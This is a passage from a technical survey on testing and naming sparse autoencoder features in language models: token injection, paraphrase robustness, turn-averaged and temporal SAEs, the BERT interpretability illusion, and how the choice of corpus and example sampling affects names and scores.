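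Ma and colleagues first compared how strongly features fired on worked-out reasoning and on general web text, and took the 100 features that differed most. For each feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning text on which it fired most strongly. They then inserted some of those tokens, usually three at a time, into ordinary passages 64 tokens long. They did this in eight ways, including putting the tokens at the front, scattering them through the passage, replacing random words with them, and inserting short phrases instead of single tokens.

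To measure the effect, they compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, using Cohen's $d$:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean strength with injection}-\text{mean strength without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If injection raises a feature's mean strength from 2 to 5 and the standard deviation is 3, the effect size $d$ is 1. A feature's class depends on its largest effect size across the eight methods.

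| Cohen's $d$ | Class |
|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven |
| Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | Context-dependent |

In the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features were in one of the three token-driven classes. The share was lower in additional tests of the two Gemma 2 models, at 43% to 56%, and most of those features were only weakly token-driven. In the one combination where Ma and colleagues compared the methods of adding tokens, grammar hardly mattered, and putting the tokens at the front of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features.

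These classes describe averages over many passages, and an average can overstate the usual effect of the injected words. In that same combination, from Gemma-3-12B, injecting the words raised the mean strength to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning text, but raised the median only to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few large responses seem to account for much of the increase in the mean.

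The test also works better for some subjects than others. Adding "therefore" to a recipe doesn't make it an argument, so a reasoning feature shouldn't fire. But adding "ballot", "senator" and "petition" does bring in a little politics, so a politics feature that fires weakly may be responding correctly. It would be more informative to add words with several senses, such as "strike" to a passage about bowling or "campaign" to one about advertising.

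### What was left after injection

Some features did not respond to injected words. Ma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of these. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that might activate it, wrote new passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most strongly. A new passage counted against the feature if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three such passages and three such paraphrases. None of the features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

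Many of the tested features responded to a template of words rather than to meaning. Feature 163 of Gemma-3-4B, for example, fires on passages that combine an opening such as "To reach", a sequence word such as "first" or "then", and a verb of obligation such as "must" or "need". It fired on directions for hikers crossing a mountain pass and on a company's steps for enforcing a privacy policy. Feature 282 fires on the first-person version ("First, I need to…"), even in a plan for reviewing a novel, but stops firing when the same reasoning is rewritten in the third person. These patterns stretch over several sentences, so both features would probably have fairly high nonlocality. A feature can therefore depend on a lot of text and still respond to a template.

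The verdict is sometimes harsher than the evidence supports. The hikers' directions are a plan, and "planning steps in order" might be a decent first name for feature 163, although its failure on some rewordings suggests that the grammar matters too. Some of the paraphrases also changed more than the wording. For feature 1123, a passage in which the writer works out how to answer a question about recent AI research seems to have become a plain statement that generative AI is advancing rapidly. This removes the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should stop firing. The search also continues until it finds three counterexamples of each kind, a very strict test that perhaps few broad features could pass. The results count heavily against naming these features "reasoning", but they don't show that the features are all low-level.

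Ma and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty itself favours cue words. In their simplified model, an activation has a fixed cue of strength $a$ in one direction, plus a part of typical length $b$ that varies randomly over $n$ other directions. An SAE with penalty $\lambda$ reduces each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. With $a=b=1$, $n=100$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, well under the threshold of 0.25, so nearly all of them disappear. The average share of the varying part's squared length that survives is at most

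$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}=2.5,$$

or about 1.4%, compared with 56% for the cue.

This would explain why an SAE might have a feature for "ballot" and none for political action. The explanation assumes that everything except the cue varies without any preferred direction. If the model instead represents political action with one stable direction, an SAE can keep that direction as easily as it keeps one for a cue word. Only tests can settle which is true for a given concept, and Ma and colleagues present the theory as a motivation for their tests.

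### Paraphrase and shuffled words

Injection keeps the words and removes the meaning. A paraphrase does the reverse. Lin and colleagues adapted this part of the earlier procedure so that it gives each feature a number. For every firing passage they prepare a paraphrase of similar length and a shuffled version with the same tokens in random order. They also record the feature's strength on an unrelated passage as a baseline. The share of the original strength that a changed version retains is

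$$R=\frac{s_{\text{changed}}-s_{\text{unrelated}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

A feature's score is its median $R$ for paraphrases minus its median $R$ for shuffled versions. Suppose the constructed feature has a strength of 8 on a passage about a strike, 6 on the paraphrase, 2 on the shuffled version and 0 on an unrelated text. Then $R$ is 0.75 for the paraphrase and 0.25 for the shuffled version, so this passage alone would give a score of 0.5. A feature for the word "strike" might have an $R$ of 0.1 for the paraphrase and 0.9 for the shuffled version, which would give a score of −0.8.

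Shuffling is a useful comparison because paraphrases often reuse some of the original words. But it doesn't destroy every kind of meaning. A shuffled election report still contains "candidate", "votes" and "recount", so its topic is still clear. A feature for the topic of elections could fire on both versions and score near zero. The score works better for meanings that depend on how the words fit together, such as who is threatening whom.

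A paraphrase used to test a tone feature has to preserve the tone. Rewriting "Oh, brilliant, another meeting" as "The speaker is unhappy about another meeting" keeps the message but loses the sarcasm. Pairs of texts that differ only in tone test the feature more directly.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a looser test, which gives a language model 15 passages that make a feature fire and has it write similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In early trials, the feature was less likely to fire on the new passages when the model was also given the feature's automatically generated name, apparently because the name led the model to write passages that lacked what the examples had in common.

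### When a feature misses a paraphrase

Translation is the most demanding kind of rewording because it can replace every word. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Karne measured the overlap between two texts as the number of features active at the last token of both, divided by the number active at the last token of either. The average overlap was 0.63 between an English sentence and its English paraphrase, 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. Some features evidently respond to meaning even when the language changes.

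Individual features are less dependable than that average might suggest. Karne selected features that had fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose names described content. They still missed between 7% and 15% of the English paraphrases, depending on the layer, and 21% to 30% of the Serbian versions. A feature named "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader called Hu in English, in Russian and in Serbian written in the Latin alphabet. It didn't fire on the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic, where only the letters differ. The name is incomplete, though not exactly wrong, because it leaves out a limit that nobody would find by testing only in English.

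A miss can also come from how the SAE selects features. Many SAEs are TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features and set the rest to zero. A feature can drop out because others scored slightly higher, even if its own score barely changed. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, give an example from GPT-2 with $k = 128$. A rare feature ranked 128th on the original sentence but 155th on a paraphrase that kept the content, so the SAE set it to zero on the paraphrase.

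Huang and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs trained on 10 million tokens. In one with 3,072 features and a $k$ of 32, rare features stayed active on 65% of paraphrases. In one with 12,288 features and a $k$ of 128, they stayed active on 58%, and on only 47% in a second, larger set of passages. Common features stayed active on more than 95% in both SAEs. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 made rare features about 15 percentage points less reliable on average across three dictionary sizes. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it only 0.6%. The problem was much smaller in a Qwen model, where rare features stayed active on at least 93% of paraphrases. Huang and colleagues also point out that some rare features may legitimately respond to the wording that a paraphrase changes. Anyone checking a name can look at the feature's score before the cutoff as well as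 whether it fired, because a small drop in score is weak evidence that the feature depended on the old words.

### How far the tests agree

If the tests all distinguish responses to meaning from responses to particular words, features with high nonlocality should be less affected by injected words and should still fire when text is paraphrased. Lin and colleagues checked this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using features that fire more on reasoning text than on other text. They repeated the injection procedure at four layers and compared the results with nonlocality. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that features more affected by injection always had lower nonlocality, and 0 would mean no relation.

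| Layer | Correlation with injection effect | Pairs in the right order | Mean, token-driven | Mean, context-dependent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 81% | 4.03 bits | 4.57 bits | 0.54 |
| 11 | −0.42 | 77% | 4.13 bits | 4.59 bits | 0.46 |
| 12 | −0.46 | 84% | 4.19 bits | 4.71 bits | 0.52 |
| 19 | −0.39 | 73% | 4.38 bits | 4.68 bits | 0.30 |

The pairs column shows how often the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in a random pair of one token-driven and one context-dependent feature. Guessing would give 50%. The pairs leave out the two middle classes, whose features are presumably harder to tell apart. Nonlocality was more weakly related to the paraphrase score, with a correlation of 0.27 over 96 features. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but nonlocality accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the paraphrase rankings.

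The class averages differ by only about half a bit or less on a scale of 7. Even the token-driven features averaged over 4 bits, equivalent to equal influence from at least 16 tokens, compared with 1 bit for the "Robert" feature in Gemma-2-2B. There is no nonlocality value above which a researcher can safely call a feature abstract. All these features had already been selected for reasoning text, so a more varied sample might separate the classes more clearly. For now, nonlocality is better for deciding which features to examine first than for classifying any one of them.

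The constructed feature would need all three tests, and mixed results might be the most informative. If it had a nonlocality of 4.5 bits, did not fire on "strike" in a bowling report, and fired on a paraphrase of the petition passage with none of the original nouns, those results would justify trying names for a kind of activity. If it fired on "ballot" in a recipe but not on the reworded petition, "words about voting" would be a safer name, even if many tokens seemed to influence it.

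## Reading a whole conversation turn instead of single tokens

Nonlocality, token injection and paraphrase are all tests of features that an SAE has already learned. A researcher can also change which features the SAE learns by changing how much text it reads at once. The vector at one token may carry the tone of a conversation, but it also carries a lot of detail about the current word and what is likely to follow. An ordinary SAE has to reconstruct all of this with a limited number of features.

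An average chatbot reply in the data described below has about 168 tokens, so an SAE with 128 active features per token produces about 21,500 activations for one reply. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of short research notes, calls many such features "boring" because they concern syntax or particular tokens.

### Averaging over a turn

One remedy comes from Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They take a turn, which is a single message from the user or the assistant, and average the vectors of all its tokens. They then train an otherwise ordinary SAE on the averages. If $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn and $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the vector at token $t$, the input and the loss are

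$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\mathbf{x}_t,\qquad \text{loss}=\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{r}\|^2,$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the average. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the SAE uses BatchTopK, a relative of TopK that keeps the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. Here it keeps an average of 128 per input. A turn therefore gets about 128 features, however long it is.

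Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large corpus of conversations between people and chatbots. Their SAE had 32,768 features. For the comparisons below, they used layer 19 and only the assistant's turns. One pass through the corpus gave about 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens for an ordinary SAE of the same size.

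Averaging the token vectors in a turn removes most word-level detail. Suppose a 100-token turn is about a dockworkers' strike. Every token's vector has a component of strength 1 for that subject, and the token "dockworkers" also has a component of strength 10 for the word itself. In the average, the subject component still has strength 1, but the word component has strength 0.1. Components that vary randomly from token to token also shrink, typically by a factor of $\sqrt{100}=10$. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

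The filter keeps whatever recurs, which may be formatting rather than meaning. For example, one turn feature is named "Structured outlines with Roman numeral hierarchical sections". Averaging can also weaken something important but brief. If ten tokens of a 200-token recipe mention a petition, the petition's strength in the average is a twentieth of its strength in those ten tokens. Models also sometimes store a summary of a sentence at its full stop, but a plain average gives that token the same weight as every other token. Der and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

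An ordinary SAE doesn't work well on the averages. Der and colleagues measured reconstruction error as a share of the input's squared length, so an SAE that always returned zeros would score 1. The token SAE had an error of 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. The turn SAE had an error of 0.097 on averages but 1.799 on single tokens, which is worse than returning zeros.

They also built a nested SAE that learns both kinds of feature together. All of its features must rebuild each token, and an inner half must rebuild the average without help from the rest:

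$$\text{loss}=\sum_{t\in T}\|\mathbf{x}_t-\mathbf{r}_t\|^2+\alpha\,\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{inner}}\|^2$$

With $\alpha=1$, its errors were 0.167 on tokens and 0.116 on averages, close to those of the two specialised SAEs. However, each kind of feature gets only half the dictionary.

### The wrong answer "95"

In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The model answers 95, but the correct answer is 88. Two of the leading turn features for this reply are named "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The token features have names such as "Digit sum calculations and numerology number sequences", and Der and colleagues found none whose name mentioned a mistake. The nested SAE did have one, named "Incorrect or hallucinated answers to word/number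 puzzles and constraints".

The mistake is hard to see one token at a time because the number 95 is wrong only as an answer to this question.

But the first name may claim too much. The printed examples for that feature are all wrong answers to nearly identical puzzles, such as 4449 as the highest number below 5555 without a 5. If the model nearly always fails at these puzzles, a feature for the type of puzzle would have the same examples as a feature for mistakes. Changing 95 to 88 in the reply and measuring the feature again would help distinguish the two. The second name has better support, because one of that feature's examples is a different kind of error, the claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100. The "95" reply is also among the second feature's printed examples, though, so the name may partly describe the reply it is supposed to explain.

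Der and colleagues browsed 316,000 turns held out from the SAEs' training and hand-picked examples that illustrated the contrast between turn and token features. The "95" reply therefore shows what a turn feature can pick up, but not how often token features miss it.

They also tried two documents of 27,000 to 30,000 tokens, about 150 times the length of an average training example. For a research paper on drawing realistic grass, the turn features included computer graphics, deep learning and academic writing. They also included "Video game mechanics, tips, and lore explanations", which relates more to how such graphics are used than to the paper's content. The token features did not include computer graphics.

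### Identifying a turn and describing it

Der and colleagues then ran larger tests on 2,000 held-out turns. A token SAE gives each feature a separate strength at every token, so they first had to make one list of features for the whole turn. They used two rankings, one by each feature's highest strength at any single token and one by its summed strength across the turn.

In the turn-matching test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given one list of feature names and ten turns, and had to pick the turn the list came from. Sonnet was right 73.9% of the time with the turn features and 95.0% with the token features ranked by strongest firing, compared with 10% for guessing. The source calls this discrimination, though it tests a whole list of names and not how well one name separates two similar features.

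To judge completeness, Sonnet saw a summary of the turn and two lists of equal length, and chose the list that described the turn more fully. It chose the turn features over the same token list in 79.7% of comparisons.

| Feature list | Turn matching | Average win rate for completeness | Average rank among five lists | Similarity to summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
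| Token, strongest firing | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Token, summed | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
| Nested, summed | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, strongest firing | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The two results are compatible. In turn matching, a name helps only if it rules out the other nine texts. If a feature fires on one turn in a thousand, there is less than a 1% chance that it also fires on any of nine random turns. If it fires on 15% of turns, that chance is $1-0.85^9$, or about 77%. A name for a rare feature, such as "the word 'dockworkers'", can therefore be almost enough to identify a turn, but a reader can't tell from it whether the turn is a news report, a joke or a plea for help. "People taking political action" might also fit another of the ten texts, but it better describes what is going on in the turn.

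The test of completeness favours broad features, however. Sonnet designed the form for the summaries, which has 24 fields including tone, certainty, intended audience and whether the text invites a reply. It then filled in the form for each turn, under instructions not to quote or paraphrase the text. A list of distinctive words is unlikely to score well when compared with such a summary. The result is still informative, because the turn features could have done badly, but the test measures completeness only by the fields on that form.

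The judge's settings matter as well. When Der and colleagues wrote the start of Sonnet's answer for it, a common way to get replies in a fixed format, Sonnet preferred the turn features over the same token list only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred the turn features 84.4% of the time with this technique and 67.8% without it. Even for Sonnet without the technique, the paper gives 79.7% in its main results and 74.8% in its comparison of judges, and Anthropic's summary gives 77%. It is safer to say that the turn features usually won than to rely on any one of these figures.

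The last column of the table compares numerical representations of the feature names with those of the summary's fields, without using a judge. The turn features come first by this measure too. The nested SAE's summed list comes a close second, but it is only fourth by Sonnet's judgement, so the order below first place is uncertain.

### Rewarding features that stay steady

Temporal SAEs, an earlier approach, still read one token at a time. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that meaning changes slowly through a text while grammar changes quickly. In the paper's example, a one-sentence definition of photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay on throughout, but a feature for plural nouns should fire only at words like "plants".

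They set aside 20% of the features as high-level and added a term to the loss that rewards those features for being similar at neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, half of this term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\,\mathbf{z}'_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\,\mathbf{z}'_j)}}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_i$ holds the strengths of the high-level features at a token, $\mathbf{z}'_i$ holds their strengths at the token before it, and $s$ is the cosine similarity between the two. The other half is the same with the roles reversed. Suppose a batch has two pairs from different texts. If each token has a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to the token from the other text, the term is about 0.37. If the features are as similar between texts as within them, so that all the similarities are 0.9, the term rises to 0.69. To keep the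 loss low, features have to stay steady within a text and differ between texts. Without the second requirement, features that never changed would minimize the loss.

The high-level features became smoother, and simple classifiers that used the temporal SAE's features were better at identifying the subject of an exam question. But the names didn't improve by the usual test. On Gemma-2-2B, the average explanation score was 0.83 for the temporal SAE and for both SAEs it was compared with. On Pythia-160m, a small model, the temporal SAE scored 0.81, and the other two scored 0.83 and 0.85.

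Der and colleagues object that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions. The constructed feature might fire on "signatures", stay inactive for a dozen words, and fire again on "town hall". A reward for similarity between neighbouring tokens discourages this pattern, whereas an average over the turn allows it. Bhalla and colleagues also tried comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. This made it much easier to tell from the features which question a token came from and harder to tell its part of speech, but hardly changed how well they revealed the subject.

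It may also be a mistake to decide in advance which features should last. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own duration. The feature keeps a running state

$$h^{(t)}=\lambda\,h^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda)\,a^{(t)},$$

where $a^{(t)}$ is its activation at token $t$ and training sets $\lambda$ between 0 and almost 1. At $\lambda=0$ the feature has no memory. At $\lambda=0.99$, half of a token's contribution remains after 69 more tokens. When Luo and colleagues measured how long features lasted in a temporal SAE, they found no clear difference between its high-level and low-level groups.

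Their study also compares how well the same explainer names lasting and short-lived features, which is rare in this field. They called the 1% of features with the highest $\lambda$ slow and the half with the lowest $\lambda$ fast. GPT-4o mini wrote names from each feature's strongest token-by-token activations and used them to predict activations on other text. The names of slow features scored 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 on Pythia-160m, while those of fast features scored 0.89 and 0.93.

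Slow features are not always broad, but in the study's examples they tended to follow broad subjects, while fast features tended to follow letters, word parts or grammar. Slow features also fired more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, so the token marked for an explainer may be a comma. This is decent evidence that reading features token by token makes some of them harder to name, although low scores could come from either bad names or a test that better suits short-lived features.

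### How long a span to choose

A turn is a convenient span for chat, but other spans can be averaged too. *Beyond Token Scale* applies the same averaging to ordinary text in pieces of 32 to 512 tokens. In the averaged SAE, 34.8% of the features passed the paper's test for semantic features, compared with 17.2% in an ordinary SAE and 16.8% in a temporal one. Averaging roughly doubled the share, but nearly two-thirds of the features still lacked a clear broad meaning.

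In the same study, a language model rewrote passages of backtracking, where a writer gives up a plan after meeting an obstacle, to remove cue words such as "wait". The study then tested whether a feature could detect the backtracking. The averaged SAE's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, and the features of the ordinary and temporal SAEs detected fewer than 5%. The test was harder for those two SAEs by design, because the rewriting removed the words they had responded to. The result still fits the earlier finding that many supposed reasoning features depend on cue words.

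Since an average keeps any wording that recurs, *Beyond Token Scale* also describes an SAE that reads one piece of text and predicts the average of the piece next to it. The prediction benefits from a shared subject but not from a phrase that appears only once. This SAE was the best at matching two pieces of the same document when they had few words in common, ranking the right partner among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE.

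The natural span for step-by-step reasoning may be a single step. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE that gives each step its own set of features. The SAE also takes the earlier steps as input, so that the features can mainly represent what the new step adds. One turn may be too short to show a relationship between two people. A reply of "Fine, do what you like" could be friendly or the end of a long quarrel, so someone naming a feature for resentment would want a span that includes both speakers.

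### Names based on whole turns

A turn feature has one strength for the entire turn, so whoever names it has no shaded words to mislead or help them. If the constructed feature were a turn feature, a researcher would know that it fired on a reply about a strike, but not which sentence made it fire.

The explainer also receives different evidence for the two kinds of feature. Der and colleagues gave Claude the 25 turns that most strongly activated each turn feature, with a single number for each turn. For each token feature, they gave it the 25 strongest examples with individual tokens marked. The names reflect this difference. One token feature was named "Tokens within poetry, limericks, and verse content", and a turn feature was named "Generating creative poetry, song lyrics, and fictional verse". Both seem to respond to verse, but the second name sounds more like a description of a text.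 Some of the turn features' advantage in completeness may therefore come from how the examples were presented, and Der and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of names were produced under different conditions.

The 25 strongest examples can also be a tiny part of what a feature responds to. One turn feature is named "Providing detailed instructions for killing, harming, or violating others" and fires on 9.8% of held-out turns, which would be about 31,000 turns. Instructions for violence probably don't make up a tenth of a chatbot's replies, even in a corpus with many attempts to provoke harmful answers. The name may fit the 25 turns perfectly but describe the thousands of others poorly. Reading whole turns would not prevent the constructed feature from getting a misleading name if its 25 strongest turns were all about election campaigns.

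## Choosing the examples that a name is based on

Suppose the constructed feature fires on 1,000 passages in a corpus. Election campaigns account for 400 of them, strikes for 300, petitions and protests for 200, and lobbying for 100. The 20 strongest firings are all on campaigns. A name based on those 20, "election campaigns", leaves out 60% of the passages on which the feature fires. A random sample of 20 would contain about eight passages on campaigns, six on strikes, four on petitions and protests, and two on lobbying. An explainer given that sample could come up with the name "people taking political action".

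A feature's strongest firings can easily come from just one part of what it covers. Suppose the strengths average 7 on campaign passages and 6 on strike passages, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. About nine of the 400 campaign passages will then exceed a strength of 9, and probably none of the 300 strike passages will. The feature responds almost as strongly to strikes, but a reader who starts with the strongest firings has to read some way down the list to find a strike passage.

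### One neuron, three meanings

The best-known warning about this is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), published when researchers still mostly examined neurons. The paper studies BERT, an older Google model that turns a sentence into vectors instead of continuing it. The team ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model. For each sentence they kept one vector of 768 numbers from the final layer, and treated each number as the activation of a neuron.

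Neuron 221 seemed to mean something different in each corpus. In Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most strongly asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described characters taking a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or coat. Anyone who had used only one of these corpora would have found a clear and convincing name for the neuron.

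To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it contained the strongest examples or random sentences. Some sets came from random directions, which mix all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did |
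|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues report 25 neurons, but their counts for the four corpora add up to only 25 sets, so this average may come from few neurons.

More troublingly, the sentences that activated a random direction most strongly had a pattern as often as a neuron's did, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to stand for anything. So a pattern among the strongest examples is weak evidence that a feature has that meaning, or any single meaning.

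This is partly because the corpora barely overlap. A simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its vector. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and tend to share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to it. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56.

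BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated the neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from the weakest band to the strongest. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single corpus, but only 1.9% in all four corpora. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

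These numbers don't transfer directly to SAE features, because an SAE feature is at zero on most text, while BERT's neurons always have some value and weren't trained to be sparse. The two causes outside the network, narrow corpora and readers who imagine patterns, apply to both SAE features and BERT's neurons.

### What the corpus contains

The corpus came up again in November 2026, in the dispute over whether neurons are already easy to interpret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) responds to the findings by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one main role, and asks which prompts and documents those findings rest on. People want interpretability mainly to anticipate what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so an explanation that works on familiar text may not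 help them much.

The post lists harder material to try: patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. testingthewaters reports no experiments, so the post gives a reason to ask what the 90% estimate is based on, but no evidence that it is too high. The same question applies to the name of a single feature. If someone plans to use the feature to monitor hostile chats, examples from news articles are a poor basis for its name.

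Random sampling is unlikely to pick up kinds of text that are very rare in a corpus. In a manual check of some of the failures, the features that missed many of Karne's Serbian sentences had names that were largely accurate on their top-activating examples. Serbian is the main language of less than 0.3% of the pages in a large public crawl of the web, compared with 40% to 45% for English, so a random 40 passages would probably include none in Serbian. Karne suggests deliberately drawing examples from several languages, but has not tested whether this produces better names.

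van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the choice of corpus and examples matters for SAE features. They repeated the naming and scoring of the same features, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their corpora were the Pile (a mixed collection often used to train models), general web text, Wikipedia and computer code, with 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each. In a separate experiment they kept the corpus fixed and changed which examples they drew, for instance ten from a feature's 100 strongest.

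They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when only the procedure changes. If every feature keeps its score, the ICC is 1. If the procedure moves scores as much as the features differ from each other, it is 0.5, and van der Ben and colleagues call anything lower poor. For the detection score, which was the most stable of their four, they found these values:

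| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the name | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Changing the explainer mattered much less than changing the examples. If this holds more widely, someone who doubts a feature's name should try other examples before switching to a better explainer.

The table shows scores, though, and a score depends on the test passages as well as the name. The names themselves stayed similar by a numerical comparison even when their scores changed a lot, but that comparison might miss a small but important change, such as the one from "political campaigns" to "campaigns". The ICC is also low when features hardly differ in how well they can be named, because $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is then small. Some of the corpus effect is legitimate, since a feature for comments in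 code should score badly on Wikipedia. However, the ICC was still poor between the Pile and general web text, which are fairly alike, so legitimate differences can't be the whole explanation.

Paulo and colleagues concluded that the corpus matters little. Their median detection score was 0.74 with their usual web text and 0.76 with the Pile. Individual features may still depend on the corpus, because their scores can rise and fall without changing the average. Van der Ben and colleagues saw this in Pythia-160M, where the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora. A stable average may be enough for comparing two SAEs, but it doesn't help someone name a particular feature.

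The corpus also determines which features can get a name. Of the Pythia features that van der Ben and colleagues sampled, 258 fired at least once on the Pile but only 215 on Wikipedia, so at least 43 would have had no examples from Wikipedia. In the larger SAE that Paulo and colleagues used, the share of features that never fired was 15% on the usual web text but 1% on the same amount of text from the Pile.

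For these reasons, van der Ben and colleagues want researchers to report the corpus and its size, the number of examples and how they chose them, the number of separate draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability.

### Strongest, random or spread across strengths

Within one corpus, the main decision is how far down the list of firings to go. The strongest examples are the least likely to be noise, and if a feature has a single clear subject, they usually show it. Drawing at random from a pool of the strongest examples is only slightly better than taking the very top ones. If the constructed feature's top 100 passages were all about campaigns, every draw of ten from that pool would produce the same wrong name.

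A random sample of all the firings includes each kind in roughly its actual proportion. With 20 examples from the constructed feature, there is about a 12% chance that none concerns lobbying. With 40, the chance is between 1% and 2%. The drawback is that if half of a feature's firings are weak and hard to explain, about half of the examples will be too.

Researchers can also sort the firings by strength, divide them into bands and take some from each. For the constructed feature, they might take two passages from each of ten bands of 100. Because every band contains the same number of passages, this gives the same mixture on average as a random sample, about eight, six, four and two. Its only advantage over random sampling is that it prevents an unlucky draw with too many strong or too many weak firings. To give the strong firings more weight, researchers can instead make each band cover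 an equal range of strengths. If only 30 passages had strengths between 8 and 10, that band would contribute as many examples as a band with 500 passages.

Paulo and colleagues compared three of these methods on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They tested each name on 100 passages where the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of firings, and 100 where it does not. The table gives median scores. Guessing would score about 0.5.

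| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzz | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random name) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The wider samples did better on two scores and worse on the third. Random sampling and sampling by tenths scored almost the same, as expected from their similar mixtures. The differences between sampling methods are small compared with those between features. With random sampling, the middle half of detection scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. Showing more examples raised the median detection score slightly, from 0.71 with ten examples to 0.74 with 40, but it was 0.73 with 60.

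Names based on the strongest examples worked better for ruling out passages where the feature does not fire, but worse for identifying its weaker firings. The medians do not show this trade-off. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest passages would not reveal the problem with weaker firings. A researcher who uses only those passages both to write a name and to test it will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

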